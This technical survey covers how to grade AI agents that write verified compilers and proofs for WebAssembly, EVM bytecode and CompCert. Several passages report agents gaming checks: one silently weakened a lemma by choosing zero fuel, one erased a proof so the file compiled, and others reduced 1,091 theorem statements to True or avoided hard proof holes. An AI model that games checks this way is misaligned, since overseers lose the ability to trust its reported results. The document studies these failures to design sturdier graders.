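The Wasmtime team adopted the interpreter and runs it in its automated tests. Trela compared how many tests the team's setup completed with different interpreters:

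| Interpreter | Tests completed | Slowest test |
|---|---|---|
| Official reference interpreter | 1,900,091 | 48 seconds |
| WasmRef-Isabelle | 2,740,908 | Less than 1 second |
| Wasmi (optimized build) | 2,793,736 | Less than 1 second |

Wasmi is an interpreter that has no correctness proof. With WasmRef-Isabelle, the testing setup completed 44% more tests than with the reference interpreter and only 2% fewer than with Wasmi. These figures cover the whole testing process, not just the interpreter. On its own, WasmRef-Isabelle is about as fast as an unoptimized build of Wasmi.

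The theorem guarantees a correct result only if the interpreter ends without crashing, so an interpreter that always crashes would satisfy it. A grader should not copy this gap. Wasmtime's tests would expose such an interpreter at once, but they could miss one that crashes only on a rare instruction. Rao and others close the gap in *Progressful Interpreters for Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation* (2025) with a Rocq interpreter whose type requires proof that each step follows the rules and that the interpreter can always continue with a valid program until it finishes. Rocq removes these proofs when it exports the program, so they do not slow it down. The trusted base for WasmRef-Isabelle also includes Isabelle's export to OCaml, some hand-written translations and the OCaml compiler.

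### Grading a compiler that targets WebAssembly: CertiCoq-Wasm

CertiCoq compiles programs written in Rocq's own programming language. Meier and colleagues added a back end that translates one of its intermediate languages into Wasm, and proved it correct against WasmCert-Coq. In simplified form, their theorem is:

```
If the program e evaluates to the value v,
and compile(e) = OK(m), then
  the module m can be instantiated,
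  and a call to its function main can run to an end at which
    the variable result represents v,
    or the variable out_of_mem is 1.
```

The theorem covers only source programs that terminate. This matters little for CertiCoq, because Rocq accepts only terminating functions. For a language such as JavaScript, which agents have tried to compile to Wasm, the grader would have to add a clause for programs that run forever.

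The word "can" also matters, because a nondeterministic module could have incorrect runs as well. Meier and colleagues point out that their generated code is deterministic where it matters, because it uses no floating-point numbers and stops when the host refuses more memory. A grader should ask for a proof of this or, better, state the theorem for every run of `main`.

The grader also has to read the definition of "represents", because the theorem would guarantee almost nothing if that definition accepted any number for any value. In the actual definition, an odd number represents a value without fields, such as 1 for `false` and 3 for `true`. An even number represents a value with fields, and is the address in memory where those fields are stored.

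A compiler could exploit the `out_of_mem` clause in the same way as CakeML's resource clause, by setting the variable to 1 in every program. The clause also affects honest users, because the generated code never frees memory and can use at most 1,920 megabytes. One benchmark checks a certificate that a 100-digit number is prime, and Meier and colleagues say the same check would run out of memory for a 150-digit number.

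The theorem assumes that the host follows the standard when it loads and runs the module, calls `main`, and checks `out_of_mem` before it reads the result. In one demonstration, Meier and colleagues ran a small smart contract on the Concordium blockchain. They had to add imports for the blockchain's functions and hand-written Wasm code to connect them to the contract. The theorem doesn't cover that hand-written code.

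The theorem also doesn't cover the last step, in which WasmCert converts the module's syntax tree into bytes. An earlier version of this step wrote the same byte for several different instructions that reinterpret bits as another type. A grader can guard against such errors by parsing the bytes with WasmCert and comparing the result with the original syntax tree.

The proof took about 21 person-months and has some 13,000 lines, plus 4,000 lines of specification. womeier's *certicoqwasm* reports that the back end is now part of CertiRocq, the successor to CertiCoq. An agent asked to write a similar compiler may therefore have seen it.

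If a grader sets a minimum speed, it should time the code that the theorem covers, before any unverified optimization. Meier and colleagues report that `wasm-opt`, an unverified optimizer, made their compiled programs 39% faster on average. In one program, it reduced the number of local variables from more than 20,000 to about 150.

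## Grading Ethereum tools: KEVM, the Lean semantics and proofs about bytecode

The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) has no undefined behaviour, because every computer that checks the network's transactions must get the same result. In that respect, it suits grading as well as WebAssembly does. But gas and network upgrades make grading harder. Every instruction uses gas, which the user pays for, and a program that runs out of gas stops. Upgrades can change the EVM's rules, so a correct semantics can become outdated.

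Most of the tools to grade are compilers. Programmers write contracts in Solidity or, less often, in Vyper, and a compiler translates them into EVM bytecode. Solidity's compiler, solc, can first translate contracts into Yul, a small intermediate language, so the grader could also use Yul as a source language.

### How the EVM runs a contract

A contract is an account with a balance, bytecode and storage. A user runs it by sending a transaction, which starts a message call. The call specifies the caller, an amount of Ether (Ethereum's currency), some input bytes and a gas budget. The contract works with three kinds of data:

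- The stack holds up to 1,024 words of 256 bits each, and instructions take their operands from it.
- Memory is an array of bytes that lasts only until the call ends.
- Storage maps words to words and persists between transactions.

This bytecode computes 2 + 3 and writes the result to storage slot 0, which is empty at first. The gas costs are those of Cancun, an upgrade from 2024, and the budget is 30,000:

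| Instruction | Gas cost | Gas left | Stack afterwards, top on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PUSH1 2` | 3 | 29,997 | 2 |
| `PUSH1 3` | 3 | 29,994 | 3, 2 |
| `ADD` | 3 | 29,991 | 5 |
| `PUSH1 0` | 3 | 29,988 | 0, 5 |
| `SSTORE` | 22,100 | 7,888 | empty |

With a budget of 20,000 gas, the program would run out at `SSTORE`. The EVM would then undo all the call's changes, and the user would still pay for the gas. A contract can also revert, for example when a customer's balance is too low, which undoes the changes too but returns the unused gas.

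Contracts call each other through the same kind of message call. The called contract gets its own stack, memory and share of the gas. If the call fails, the EVM undoes only that call's changes, and the calling contract's code can determine how to continue.

### KEVM and its rules

KEVM defines the EVM in the K framework, which the section on C introduced. Hildenbrandt, Saxena and colleagues (2018), in *KEVM*, represent the state of a run with cells such as these:

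| Cell | Contents |
|---|---|
| `k` | What remains to be executed |
| `schedule` | The network upgrade whose rules apply |
| `program`, `pc` | The bytecode and the current position in it |
| `wordStack`, `localMem` | The stack and the memory |
| `gas` | The gas left |
| `callStack` | The suspended calls |
| `accounts` | The balance, code and storage of every account |

KEVM uses separate rules to charge for an instruction and to carry it out. Combined and simplified, the rules for `ADD` amount to this:

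```
rule <k> ADD => . ... </k>
     <schedule> S </schedule>
     <wordStack> A : B : REST => (A +Word B) : REST </wordStack>
     <gas> G => G -Int Gverylow < S > </gas>
  requires Gverylow < S > <=Int G
```

The single dot means nothing remains of the instruction. `+Word` adds modulo 2^256, and `Gverylow < S >` is the amount of gas used by the arithmetic instructions that need the least, which is 3 under upgrade `S`. In the example, the rule replaces 3 and 2 on the stack with 5 and lowers the gas from 29,994 to 29,991. Another rule ends the call if there is too little gas.

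Ethereum has an official test suite that specifies starting states and expected results for every implementation of the EVM. Hildenbrandt, Saxena and colleagues (2017) report in *KEVM* that an early version of KEVM passed all 40,683 tests then in the suite.

KEVM can also run bytecode symbolically. Suppose a token contract holds a balance `B` for the caller, who wants to transfer `V` tokens. K leaves both as symbols and splits the run where the bytecode compares them. The proof must show that the caller's balance ends as `B - V` if `V <= B`, and that the contract reverts otherwise. One proof covers every balance and amount. Hildenbrandt and colleagues used this method to verify two token contracts, written in different languages, against the same specification. As with C, each proof is about a single program.

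### A Lean semantics that follows the tests

The best-known definition for proving theorems in Lean is EVMYulLean, which covers both the EVM and Yul. Nethermind developed it and describes the work in *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026). The company started from the Yellow Paper, Ethereum's mathematical description of the EVM, and kept the paper's function names so that readers can compare the two. But the official tests sometimes required different behaviour, such as charging for additional memory before calculating the rest of an instruction's cost. In such cases Nethermind followed the tests and often consulted KEVM to understand them.

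Unlike WebAssembly's formal rules, the EVM's are not binding, so a grader of EVM tools has to treat the test suite as part of the definition. EVMYulLean passes 22,330 of the 22,332 tests for Cancun, and its developers consider the other two unclear.

Passing the tests doesn't rule out errors in cases the tests miss. Agents working on the proofs described below found that very long memory reads returned no data in their version of the model. A proof that two independent definitions agree would provide more assurance. Runtime Verification's *EVM Equivalence* project aims to prove that KEVM and EVMYulLean agree. K translates KEVM's rules into Lean, and the project then compares the two definitions one instruction at a time. The comparison still contains axioms and unfinished proofs. Even a complete proof would be weaker evidence than one for fully independent definitions, because EVMYulLean's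 developers used KEVM to settle doubtful cases.

The Yul half of EVMYulLean warrants more caution. Yul has no official tests, so the developers wrote a small suite themselves. The model omits gas, the instructions that create contracts, and the instructions that inspect a contract's code. A grader who uses Yul as the source language should exclude programs that use these features or first define them in the model.

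### Network upgrades

EVMYulLean covers only Cancun. Two major upgrades, Prague and Osaka, had already followed when Nethermind announced the model in February 2026. Osaka added an instruction, `CLZ`, that counts the leading zero bits in a word. Under Cancun, the byte that encodes `CLZ` is an invalid instruction and ends the call. A compiler that correctly uses `CLZ` for the current network would therefore fail. The task has to name the upgrade, and submitters have to set their compilers to target it.

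KEVM handles upgrades through the `schedule` cell, so one release can cover several sets of rules. The grader should check that the chosen release has a schedule for the required upgrade and passes that upgrade's tests. Jaune, a newer semantics in Lean, covers the upgrades from Prague through BPO2, which adjusts network parameters after Osaka. It passes all 34,005 supported test cases for these upgrades.

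After an Ethereum upgrade, someone has to check old proofs against the new semantics. Nobody can change a contract's bytecode after deployment, but an upgrade can change what the bytecode does. Cancun, for example, restricted `SELFDESTRUCT`, which used to delete the contract that executed it and now does so only in the transaction that created the contract.

### EquiVM: a proof for each piece of bytecode

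EquiVM is a Lean framework for proving that bytecode refines a high-level model, whichever compiler produced the bytecode. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, extended EVMYulLean for this purpose, and their version passes all the Cancun tests. They write the high-level models in Stele, a specification language that resembles Solidity. For a contract that is already deployed, the theorem is essentially:

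```
For every state of the accounts, every call and every gas budget,
  the bytecode runs out of gas, or
  the Stele model, given the same call in the same state,
  has a run with a matching result.
```

The definition of "matching" has a clause for each way in which the bytecode can end:

| Result of the bytecode | What the Stele model must do |
|---|---|
| Success | Succeed with the same final accounts and the same return values |
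| Revert | Revert, find no function for the call, or fail to decode the input |
| Halt at the instruction `INVALID` | Revert |
| Attempt to change the state during a read-only call | Stop with the same error |
| Any other error, such as an illegal jump | Nothing matches, so the proof must exclude it |

The third row is needed because older versions of solc used `INVALID` for failed assertions and division by zero. The accounts in the first row include every contract's storage and balance, so bytecode that returned the right answer but changed another account's balance would fail.

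A similar theorem covers deployment. When someone deploys a contract, the EVM runs a separate piece of bytecode that sets up the contract's storage and returns its permanent code. The permanent code can contain constants chosen at deployment, so the theorem holds for every value they can take.

Contracts often call other contracts whose source code is unavailable. Stele handles such a call by running the other contract's bytecode in the EVM semantics. The theorem therefore makes no assumption about that code, which may call the first contract again before returning.

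The theorem does not compare revert messages or events, which are log entries that contracts write for programs outside the network. A compiler that removed every event would pass, although wallets use events to detect incoming payments. A grader who cares about revert messages or events has to test them separately.

### The ERC20 transfer

ERC20 is the standard interface for tokens on Ethereum. The Stele model of the `transfer` function in one such contract has four lines:

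```
require(balanceOf[msg.sender] >= value);
balanceOf[msg.sender] -= value;
balanceOf[to] = (balanceOf[to] + value) is uint256;
return true;
```

Suppose Alice has 100 tokens, Bob has 5, and Alice sends him 30. In the model, `balanceOf` is a table with an entry for each address. The bytecode has only numbered storage slots. Since `balanceOf` is the contract's first variable, solc assigns it slot 0 and puts Alice's balance in slot `keccak(Alice, 0)`, where `keccak` is a hash function. The bytecode reads 100 from this slot, writes back 70, and then changes Bob's slot from 5 to 35. Each model comes with a description of the contract's storage layout, so the proof can match these slots with the table entries. The bytecode then returns `true` as a 32-byte word containing 1.

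Integers in Stele have no maximum size, so the model must state what happens on overflow. The guard `is uint256` makes the function revert if Bob's new balance would need more than 256 bits. Bytecode from solc 0.8 or later does the same. In earlier versions, addition wrapped around, so the maximum balance plus one token became 0. If a compiler omitted the overflow check, the bytecode would succeed where the model reverts, and the proof would fail. The subtraction needs no guard because the first line ensures the result isn't negative.

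Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou also proved that the sum of all balances in the model always equals the total supply. They used the refinement theorem to transfer this result to the bytecode. The final statement doesn't mention Stele, so a reader who cares only about the total supply doesn't have to read the model. It assumes that the storage layout never puts two variables or table entries in the same slot.

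### How agents produce the proofs

The work has two phases. In the first, a script translates the Solidity source into a draft model, and an agent fills the gaps the script leaves, mainly where the source contains assembly code. The agent then runs the model and the bytecode on the same random inputs, corrects the model where the results differ, and compares each function with the bytecode. Scripts also generate the theorem statements, leaving the proofs blank for the agent to fill in later.

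In the second phase, an agent writes the proofs and can use a 49,000-line library with at least one lemma for each EVM instruction. The lemmas all describe a run that has either exhausted its gas or reached a state with a certain position, stack, memory and set of accounts. The agent chains them to follow the bytecode from start to end. Because the lemmas already cover running out of gas, the proof doesn't need a separate case for it at every instruction. Rewriting the first two proofs with these lemmas shortened one from 2,868 lines to 1,203 and the other from 2,390 to 493. The proof of a loop needs an invariant (a condition that holds on every pass) and a quantity that decreases on each pass.

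Agents have proved 35 contracts this way, with 11,146 lines of compiled source code. Nearly all come from production systems. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured the work on nine of them in detail, all with GPT-6 Astra:

| Contract | Bytecode (bytes) | Lines of proof | Human prompts | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | 3,865 | 19,879 | 2 | 6 h 09 min |
| LlamaLend Vault | 8,635 | 38,126 | 1 | 9 h 16 min |
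| Morpho Blue | 15,623 | 84,090 | 1 | 14 h 11 min |
| Safe | 11,874 | 58,986 | 2 | 18 h 14 min |
| EAS | 17,208 | 79,681 | 2 | 22 h 10 min |
| Comet | 18,599 | 155,651 | 6 | 25 h 40 min |
| Uniswap v4 PoolManager | 24,009 | 145,336 | 1 | 27 h 09 min |
| Uniswap v3 Pool | 22,142 | 162,053 | 1 | 30 h 17 min |
| MetaMorpho | 19,708 | 199,933 | 5 | 34 h 30 min |

Four of the nine needed only the initial prompt. The first phase took another one to five hours for each of the seven contracts where it was measured. Lean takes 4 to 46 minutes to check a finished proof. The whole evaluation ran within one month on two $200-a-month subscriptions.

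When the source code of Safe changed, an agent repaired the proof in under two hours, compared with eighteen hours for the original proof. Repairing it for a different optimizer setting took 28 minutes, but repairing it for solc's Yul-based pipeline took eleven hours and 14 prompts, because almost all of the bytecode changed. A grader who compares several compilers on the same contract will therefore probably need a nearly new proof for each compiler.

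Four of the nine theorems have side conditions, which the grader must read. Some are harmless, such as the one in Comet's theorem that excludes gas budgets millions of times larger than a whole block of transactions can supply. But one condition in the PoolManager theorem excludes calls that request an extremely large number of storage slots. The bytecode returns a malformed array for these calls, and Stele cannot express that result. The LlamaLend theorem assumes that certain storage slots contain valid addresses. A grader relying on it would also want a proof that the contract keeps those addresses valid.

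### Why this grades the output and not the compiler

An EquiVM proof covers every call to one contract. The same compiler may still mistranslate another contract, so proofs for 35 pieces of bytecode provide little evidence about a compiler in general. To judge a submitted compiler, a grader could choose a set of contracts, compile them, and have agents prove each result correct. This would check those contracts more thoroughly than tests, but it would provide no stronger evidence about other contracts. A failed proof attempt is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have given up on correct bytecode.

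Each contract also needs its own model, and the grader must check that the model agrees with the source program. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou rightly say that a mistake in the model can't make a false statement about the bytecode provable. But it can make the theorem useless for judging the compiler. The agent corrects the model whenever it differs from the bytecode, so it could copy a compiler bug into the model and then prove that the two agree.

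Much here depends on human judgment. For example, while preparing EAS and MetaMorpho, the agents ran into a known solc bug that random tests had missed. When a contract replaces an array in storage, the bytecode should clear the old slots in a loop. If it has to clear four slots starting at number 2^256 − 2, the end of the range wraps around to slot 2. The loop then starts past its end, so it stops without clearing anything and the old data remains. The agents reproduced the bug, and the researchers told them to use a newer version of solc.

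In another case, EAS accepted input containing a negative pointer, which the model rejected. This time the researchers changed the model, because Ethereum's calling convention doesn't specify what a contract must do with malformed input. Both cases began as a difference between the model and the bytecode, but only one was a compiler bug. When a compiler is being graded, someone other than the submitter should decide whether such a difference is a bug, and should derive the model from the source language's rules before looking at the bytecode.

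Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou mention that a team found several bugs in Vyper's compiler while using KEVM to verify Ethereum's deposit contract, which was compiled with Vyper.

### Putting gas into the target theorem

Every EVM program either finishes or runs out of gas. EquiVM's EVM model can therefore use the gas budget plus one as its fuel, and the target theorem needs no clause for programs that run forever.

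But EquiVM's theorem accepts every run that exhausts its gas, which leaves a loophole like CakeML's resource clause. Suppose a compiler translates every contract into this loop:

```
JUMPDEST, PUSH1 0, JUMP
```

`JUMPDEST` marks a place that a jump may go to, here position 0. Each round costs 12 gas, so every call runs out of gas whatever its budget, and the theorem holds for any Stele model. A grader can close the loophole with a second statement:

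```
For every call that the model completes,
  there is a gas budget with which the bytecode completes it too.
```

This still allows bytecode that needs more gas than the block gas limit, so the grader should also run typical calls and compare their gas use with that of solc's output.

For an optimizer from bytecode to bytecode, the grader can put gas into the theorem itself, since both programs have a gas cost. Take the two instructions `PUSH1 0, ADD`, which add 0 to the top of the stack. Removing them is correct and saves 6 gas. But if only 5 gas is left, the original program stops and the optimized one continues, so requiring equal results for every budget would reject the optimization. A better theorem is:

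```
If p returns or reverts with gas budget g,
then opt(p) does the same with gas budget g.
```

This criterion guarantees that optimized code never needs more gas than the original, and the endless loop fails it. Programs that read the remaining gas need an exception, because any gas saving changes the value they read. Stele handles this by letting such a read return any number, much as C allows several evaluation orders.

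*Formally Verified EVM Block-Optimizations*, by Albert, Genaim and colleagues, uses Rocq to prove that optimized code is correct for blocks without jumps. This makes a convenient small task because these blocks have no loops.

### Verity

Grading a compiler for all programs requires a semantics of the compiler's source language, and Solidity has no official one. Verity avoids this problem by using a new contract language embedded in Lean, so each contract is also a Lean definition. A programmer writes a specification, an implementation and a proof that the implementation meets the specification. For a token's `mint` function, the specification in Verity's documentation requires the recipient's balance and the total supply to increase by the given amount, and all other balances to stay the same. The project has verified eight example contracts.

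Verity's developer used AI agents to build the compiler and its proof. The compiler translates a contract through two intermediate forms into Yul, and solc translates the Yul into bytecode. According to Verity's *Trust Assumptions and Verification Boundaries*, the proof stops at Yul, so the last step depends on one fixed version of solc. Every theorem in Verity would still hold if solc mistranslated the Yul program.

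There are also gaps before that point. Lean generates two versions of each contract from the same text, one for proofs and one for the compiler. The program that does this hasn't been proved correct, so a bug in it could make the two versions differ. The step that connects a call to the right function is an assumption of the final theorem. Verity's list of axioms is empty, but such a list doesn't include theorem assumptions, so the grader has to find this one in the theorem statement. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou add that the theorem doesn't cover loops or calls to other contracts. Eight of the nine contracts they measured in detail contain loops.

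### Compilers that reach bytecode

Other projects prove different parts of the route from source code to bytecode:

| Project | Source language | Target | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verity | Contract language in Lean | Yul | Restricted set of programs |
| DeepSEA | DeepSEA | EVM bytecode | Some proofs about pointers incomplete |
| Solidus | Yul | EVM bytecode | Complete for the back end; no Solidity front end |
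| Verifereum | Vyper | EVM bytecode | In progress |

DeepSEA, by Sjöberg, Dave and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt in Rocq. Its language allows only a few kinds of loop, all of which terminate.

Solidus is a more useful model for a grader because agents built it against an existing semantics. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes the project, which uses a modified copy of EVMYulLean. No human wrote or read any of its code. The work took about 1,700 hours of agent time and would have cost around $150,000 at normal prices. The theorem is that the compiled bytecode gives the same outputs as the Yul program, apart from details such as gas and memory layout.

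People still had to decide what the theorem should be. Agents spent days trying to prove that the two programs agree for every concrete state of the contracts around them. A human then suggested treating those contracts as an unknown function that always returns the same result for the same call. The resulting theorem was stronger and easier to prove. Paradigm also found that agents drift from the intended specification, or game it, when they can decide which changes to it are acceptable.

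Solidus has no totality theorem, so tests are the only evidence that it accepts the programs it should. On Paradigm's own tests, its bytecode is almost three times as long as solc's. Ethereum limits a deployed contract to 24,576 bytes, and the Uniswap v4 PoolManager already takes up 24,009 bytes with solc, so at that ratio it would be far too large to deploy. Paradigm has made this weakness the subject of a public challenge, in which entrants must improve the compiler while proving the same theorem. A grader can copy this format, but should keep a hidden set of programs that the compiler must still accept. Otherwise, an entrant could improve the average by rejecting difficult programs.

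Verity ends at Yul and Solidus begins there, but their theorems could be combined to remove solc only if both used the same definition of Yul, and Solidus has changed its copy. In *A Formalization of the Yul Language and Some Verified Yul Code Transformations*, Coglio and McCarthy (2025) give another definition, written in the proof assistant ACL2. They used it to prove several of solc's transformations correct, which makes it a good starting point for tasks about Yul optimizers.

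Paradigm has also written a Lean semantics for Solidity, using solc as the only reference, and offers points to anyone who finds a program on which the two disagree. A grader shouldn't rely on the semantics to decide whether a Solidity compiler is correct until people have been searching for such programs for some time.

Vyper is currently the better starting point for a complete compiler. Vyper's *Deep Verification* reports that the Verifereum project has defined both Vyper and the EVM in HOL4, so a grader can already state a theorem relating source code to bytecode, even though Verifereum's compiler proof is unfinished. As with CakeML, the agent would have to work in HOL4.

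An agent can also write bytecode directly. In *evm-smith*, leonardoalt asked Claude for a contract that exchanges Ether for tokens, and Claude produced 86 bytes of bytecode and a Lean proof that the contract stays solvent. Writing bytecode directly removes the compiler from the trusted base, but the grader then needs a specification for every contract.

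## Grading by a proof about the whole compiler

Agents can now finish large compiler proofs. In February 2026, an agent guided by Paraskevopoulou proved one compiler pass correct in about four days. That summer, agents directed by one member of Wang's team moved the whole verified core of CompCert to another proof assistant in about six weeks. A grader can learn from both projects how to set such a task, what resources it requires and how to judge an incomplete attempt.

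### What the agent receives

The grader hands over a project in which some files are fixed and others are incomplete. Without its details, a task in Lean could look like this:

```
-- fixed by the grader
import Source.Semantics
import Target.Semantics
import Refinement

-- the agent writes the compiler
def compile (p : Source.Program) : Result Target.Program := sorry

-- the grader fixes the statement, the agent writes the proof
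theorem compile_correct (p : Source.Program) (c : Target.Program) :
  compile p = OK c → Refines (Target.behaviours c) (Source.behaviours p)
  := sorry
```

`Refines` stands for the relation between behaviours from the second section. A totality clause would follow as another theorem. The agent has finished when no `sorry` remains.

In a smaller version of the task, the compiler already exists and the agent writes only the proof, as Paraskevopoulou's agent did. The two versions test different skills. An agent that writes both parts can simplify the compiler whenever the proof gets difficult, for example by dropping an optimization. The theorem stays true but the compiler gets worse, so grading the full version also requires the totality clause and a set of speed tests. An agent that has to prove existing code correct can't simplify the compiler to make the proof easier.

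The fixed files may contain mistakes too, and the agent needs a way to report them. Wang and colleagues froze their translated definitions before the main proof work began, but two errors were found later. In one, converting the floating-point number 1.0 from single to double precision and then to an integer gave 0. The team reopened the definition only after the agents proved in Lean that the affected statements were false. Failing to find a proof was not enough. A grader can adopt the same rule by accepting a machine-checked counterexample to the target theorem as a valid submission.

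### Scoring an unfinished proof

An agent that runs out of time leaves holes in its proof, but the grader may still want to compare unfinished attempts. One natural way is to compare which passes each agent proved, if the intermediate languages have fixed semantics, as CompCert's do. An agent that proves every pass from RTL to assembly has produced a verified back end. If it proves the same number of passes scattered across the compiler, the theorems don't combine, and the result is much less useful.

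A finer unit is the proof obligation, a statement that the agent has to prove. The grader must fix the list of obligations in advance, because otherwise an agent could raise its score by splitting one lemma into twenty. The grader also needs a rule for when an obligation counts as proved. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes Rocq proofs. The paper accepts a proof only if Rocq accepts the project, the theorem statement is unchanged, the file contains no command that skips a proof, and the project contains no new axioms.

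Even with such rules, the percentage of closed obligations can mislead, because most obligations are easy. RAIN's main test used 100 theorems from a collection of open-source Rocq projects. In that collection, about 92% of the theorems have human proofs of at most 30 steps. Over ten attempts at each theorem, RAIN's results were:

| Length of the human proof | Theorems | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
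| At most 30 steps | 89 | 95.7% |
| More than 30 steps | 11 | 51.8% |
| All | 100 | 90.9% |

An agent that matched RAIN on the short proofs and failed every long one would still score 85%. Eleven long proofs are a small sample, but Zhou and colleagues cite a similar drop for a prover tested on seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. That prover succeeded on 77% of theorems on average, but on only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. Scoring the best of ten attempts would hide most of RAIN's difficulty with long theorems, because it proved nine of the eleven at least once in ten tries.

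A compiler proof has the same imbalance. The Lean port of CompCert had 4,908 obligations, and 1,820 of them were in general libraries and floating-point arithmetic. An agent could therefore prove 37% of the obligations without proving anything about a compiler. Only 12 obligations were in the files that combine the passes into the final theorem.

Agents also tend to pick the easy work. Paraskevopoulou reports that the agent quickly finished the trivial cases among the thirteen in its main theorem, and sometimes avoided the difficult holes. The last two holes in the body of that proof turned out to depend on the false assumption that certain variables always have different names. The agent repaired the proof by treating equal names as a separate case. Someone counting holes just before the repair would have thought the proof almost finished, although neither remaining hole could be filled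 as it stood.

It is therefore better to record the target theorem as proved or unproved, and to use partial results only to describe an attempt. The grader can list the completed passes, give separate success rates for long and short proofs, and search for counterexamples to the unproved statements.

### A pass of CertiRocq

The pass that Paraskevopoulou's agent proved correct belongs to CertiRocq, the compiler formerly called CertiCoq. It translates programs into administrative normal form (ANF), in which every intermediate result has a name:

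```
f (g x)      becomes      let a = g x in
                          let r = f a in
                          ret r
```

At this point, CertiRocq can instead use a pass that translates programs into continuation-passing style (CPS), where each function takes an extra argument that represents the rest of the computation. Paraskevopoulou and a colleague had proved the CPS pass correct by hand in 2021, after several months of work. An attempt to prove the ANF pass by hand had ended after about 1,200 lines because the proof was too complex and time-consuming.

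The agent was Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It first tried to complete the abandoned proof, but stalled and kept repeating similar failed attempts. Paraskevopoulou then had it start again, with the finished CPS proof as a template. Apart from some conditions on variable names, the main theorem is:

```
If the source expression e evaluates to the value v,
and the pass turns e into the code C with the result variable r, then
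  for every continuation k,
  if k gives a result when r holds the translation of v,
  then C followed by k gives a matching result.
```

For `f (g x)`, the proof applies the induction hypothesis for `g x` with `let r = f a in k` as the continuation. The agent's first version of the theorem had no continuation, so the induction would have failed. The agent added it after Paraskevopoulou pointed this out.

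The preprint from February 2026 breaks both proofs down by part:

| What the part proves | Lines in the human CPS proof | Lines in the agent's ANF proof |
|---|---|---|
| The main theorem | 2,243 | 4,755 |
| The choice of new variable names doesn't matter | 1,860 | 1,914 |
| The executable pass agrees with its definition by rules | 763 | 864 |
| Theorems about whole programs and separate compilation | 428 | 250 |
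| Total | 5,294 | 7,783 |

In the published version, Paraskevopoulou gives lower figures of about 6,000 lines for the agent's proof and 4,200 for the human one, and a development time of 94.5 hours instead of about 96. By either count, the agent's proof is more than 40% longer, partly because its pass produces ANF code, which is built from fragments that the proof has to join together. Paraskevopoulou also considers the agent's proof wordier.

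The third part was conceptually the simplest and the closest to its template, but the agent struggled with it. It copied the whole text of the CPS proof and fixed the type errors one by one, instead of adapting the proof. It ran the Rocq compiler 132 times for these 864 lines, compared with 141 for the 1,914 lines of the second part. A grader who weights obligations by how difficult they look to a person may therefore get the weights wrong.

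### Why the theorem covers only terminating programs

To cover programs that run forever, the CPS proof shows that if the source program times out with some amount of fuel, the compiled program times out with at least as much. The agent's counterexample for the ANF pass is very small, the application of one variable to another:

| Program | Steps |
|---|---|
| `x1 x2` | 3: two variable lookups and the application |
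| `let r = x1 x2 in ret r` | 2: the application and one variable lookup |

The source program times out with 2 units of fuel. The compiled program finishes with 2 units or more, so giving it more fuel can't make it time out. As with inlining in CakeML, the translation is correct but the proof technique fails.

The agent quietly dropped the condition that the compiled program's fuel be at least as large as the source program's. This left only the claim that the compiled program times out with some amount of fuel. The agent proved this by choosing zero fuel, which makes any program that needs at least one step time out. Rocq accepted the proof, and Paraskevopoulou noticed the change only when the weakened lemma was not strong enough to prove the theorem about whole programs. If a grader had fixed that final theorem in advance, the agent could still have weakened its own lemma, but it could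 not have finished the final proof with it.

The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how Paraskevopoulou has since closed this gap, using language models to extend the proof to programs that run forever and to a richer source language. This worked, though "not without frustration and limitations", and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was considerably more effective than Claude Opus 4.6.

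### What the human contributed

Paraskevopoulou wrote 114 prompts over five days, during which the agent was active for about 63 hours and ran the Rocq compiler 872 times. The first prompt was a request for a proof similar to the CPS proof, and the agent then worked for more than four hours without further input. Many later prompts were instructions to prove a particular lemma next or to carry on. Others were corrections, such as "It compiled because you erased the proof."

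A few prompts contained mathematics, and the most important of these concerned data structures with repeated fields, such as a pair `(x, x)`. The pass gives both fields the same variable name, and the agent had no good way to handle this in the proof. Paraskevopoulou suggested first proving that fields with the same name have the same value, and explained in plain language how to use this fact. Without this help, the agent might have stalled as it had in the first attempt, so the result does not show that it could have completed the task alone.

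According to the published abstract, no human wrote any proof code. The preprint mentions one small exception, in which Paraskevopoulou corrected two proof commands by hand near the end of the third part.

### Moving CompCert to Lean

CompCert4Lean covers the proved part of CompCert 3.17 for one processor family, from the typed syntax tree of C to x86-64 assembly. It includes every intermediate language and its semantics, the memory model and the final theorem. This part of CompCert has 149,038 lines of Rocq, and the port has 391,963 lines of Lean. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at first and GPT-6 Astra from 17 September 2026.

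When many agents work in parallel, an error in a shared definition spreads to every file that uses it. Wang and colleagues therefore had the agents finish and check the definitions before most of the proofs:

1. Test the risky design choices on small examples.
2. Translate all definitions and theorem statements, and leave most proofs open.
3. Compare the translation with the Rocq source and repair it.
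4. Freeze the statements and write the proofs.

One risky choice was how to represent the infinite traces of programs that never stop. Rocq can define an infinite sequence directly as data, but the version of Lean in use could not, so the agents represented each trace as a function that returns the event at a given position. Before anyone built on this representation, the agents used it to reconstruct CompCert's proof that every program has a behaviour.

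The second step divided the project into 166 units, and agents translated each unit once the units it depended on were ready. The first audit then found the 1,091 theorem statements that agents had reduced to `True`. It also found that the file meant to build the whole project imported none of the translated modules, so a successful build had checked almost nothing. The human tentatively suggested replacing the trivial statements with `sorry`. An agent objected that the exact statements had to be restored, with only their proofs left open. The same distinction applies in a task with a fixed theorem, between a submission with an unfinished proof and one that no longer states the required theorem.

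The definitions went through eleven broad rounds of review before they were stable. At the peak, 104 units had at least one finding rated critical. The last broad round found one such unit, and a further check closed the remaining findings.

Of the 4,908 obligations, 170 already had proofs when the proof phase began. Automatic agents, which usually received up to four related obligations at a time, brought the total to 4,437, or 90%. The compiler theorem was still unproved, because some of the missing proofs were about compiler passes. Many others concerned basic facts, including 161 about integers. The human then stopped the automatic process and closed the remaining 471 obligations in guided sessions.

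The recorded token use, which covers text that the models read as well as text they wrote, was:

| Work | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design tests | 9.1 | 11% |
| Translating definitions and statements | 2.2 | 3% |
| Reviewing and repairing them | 49.0 | 59% |
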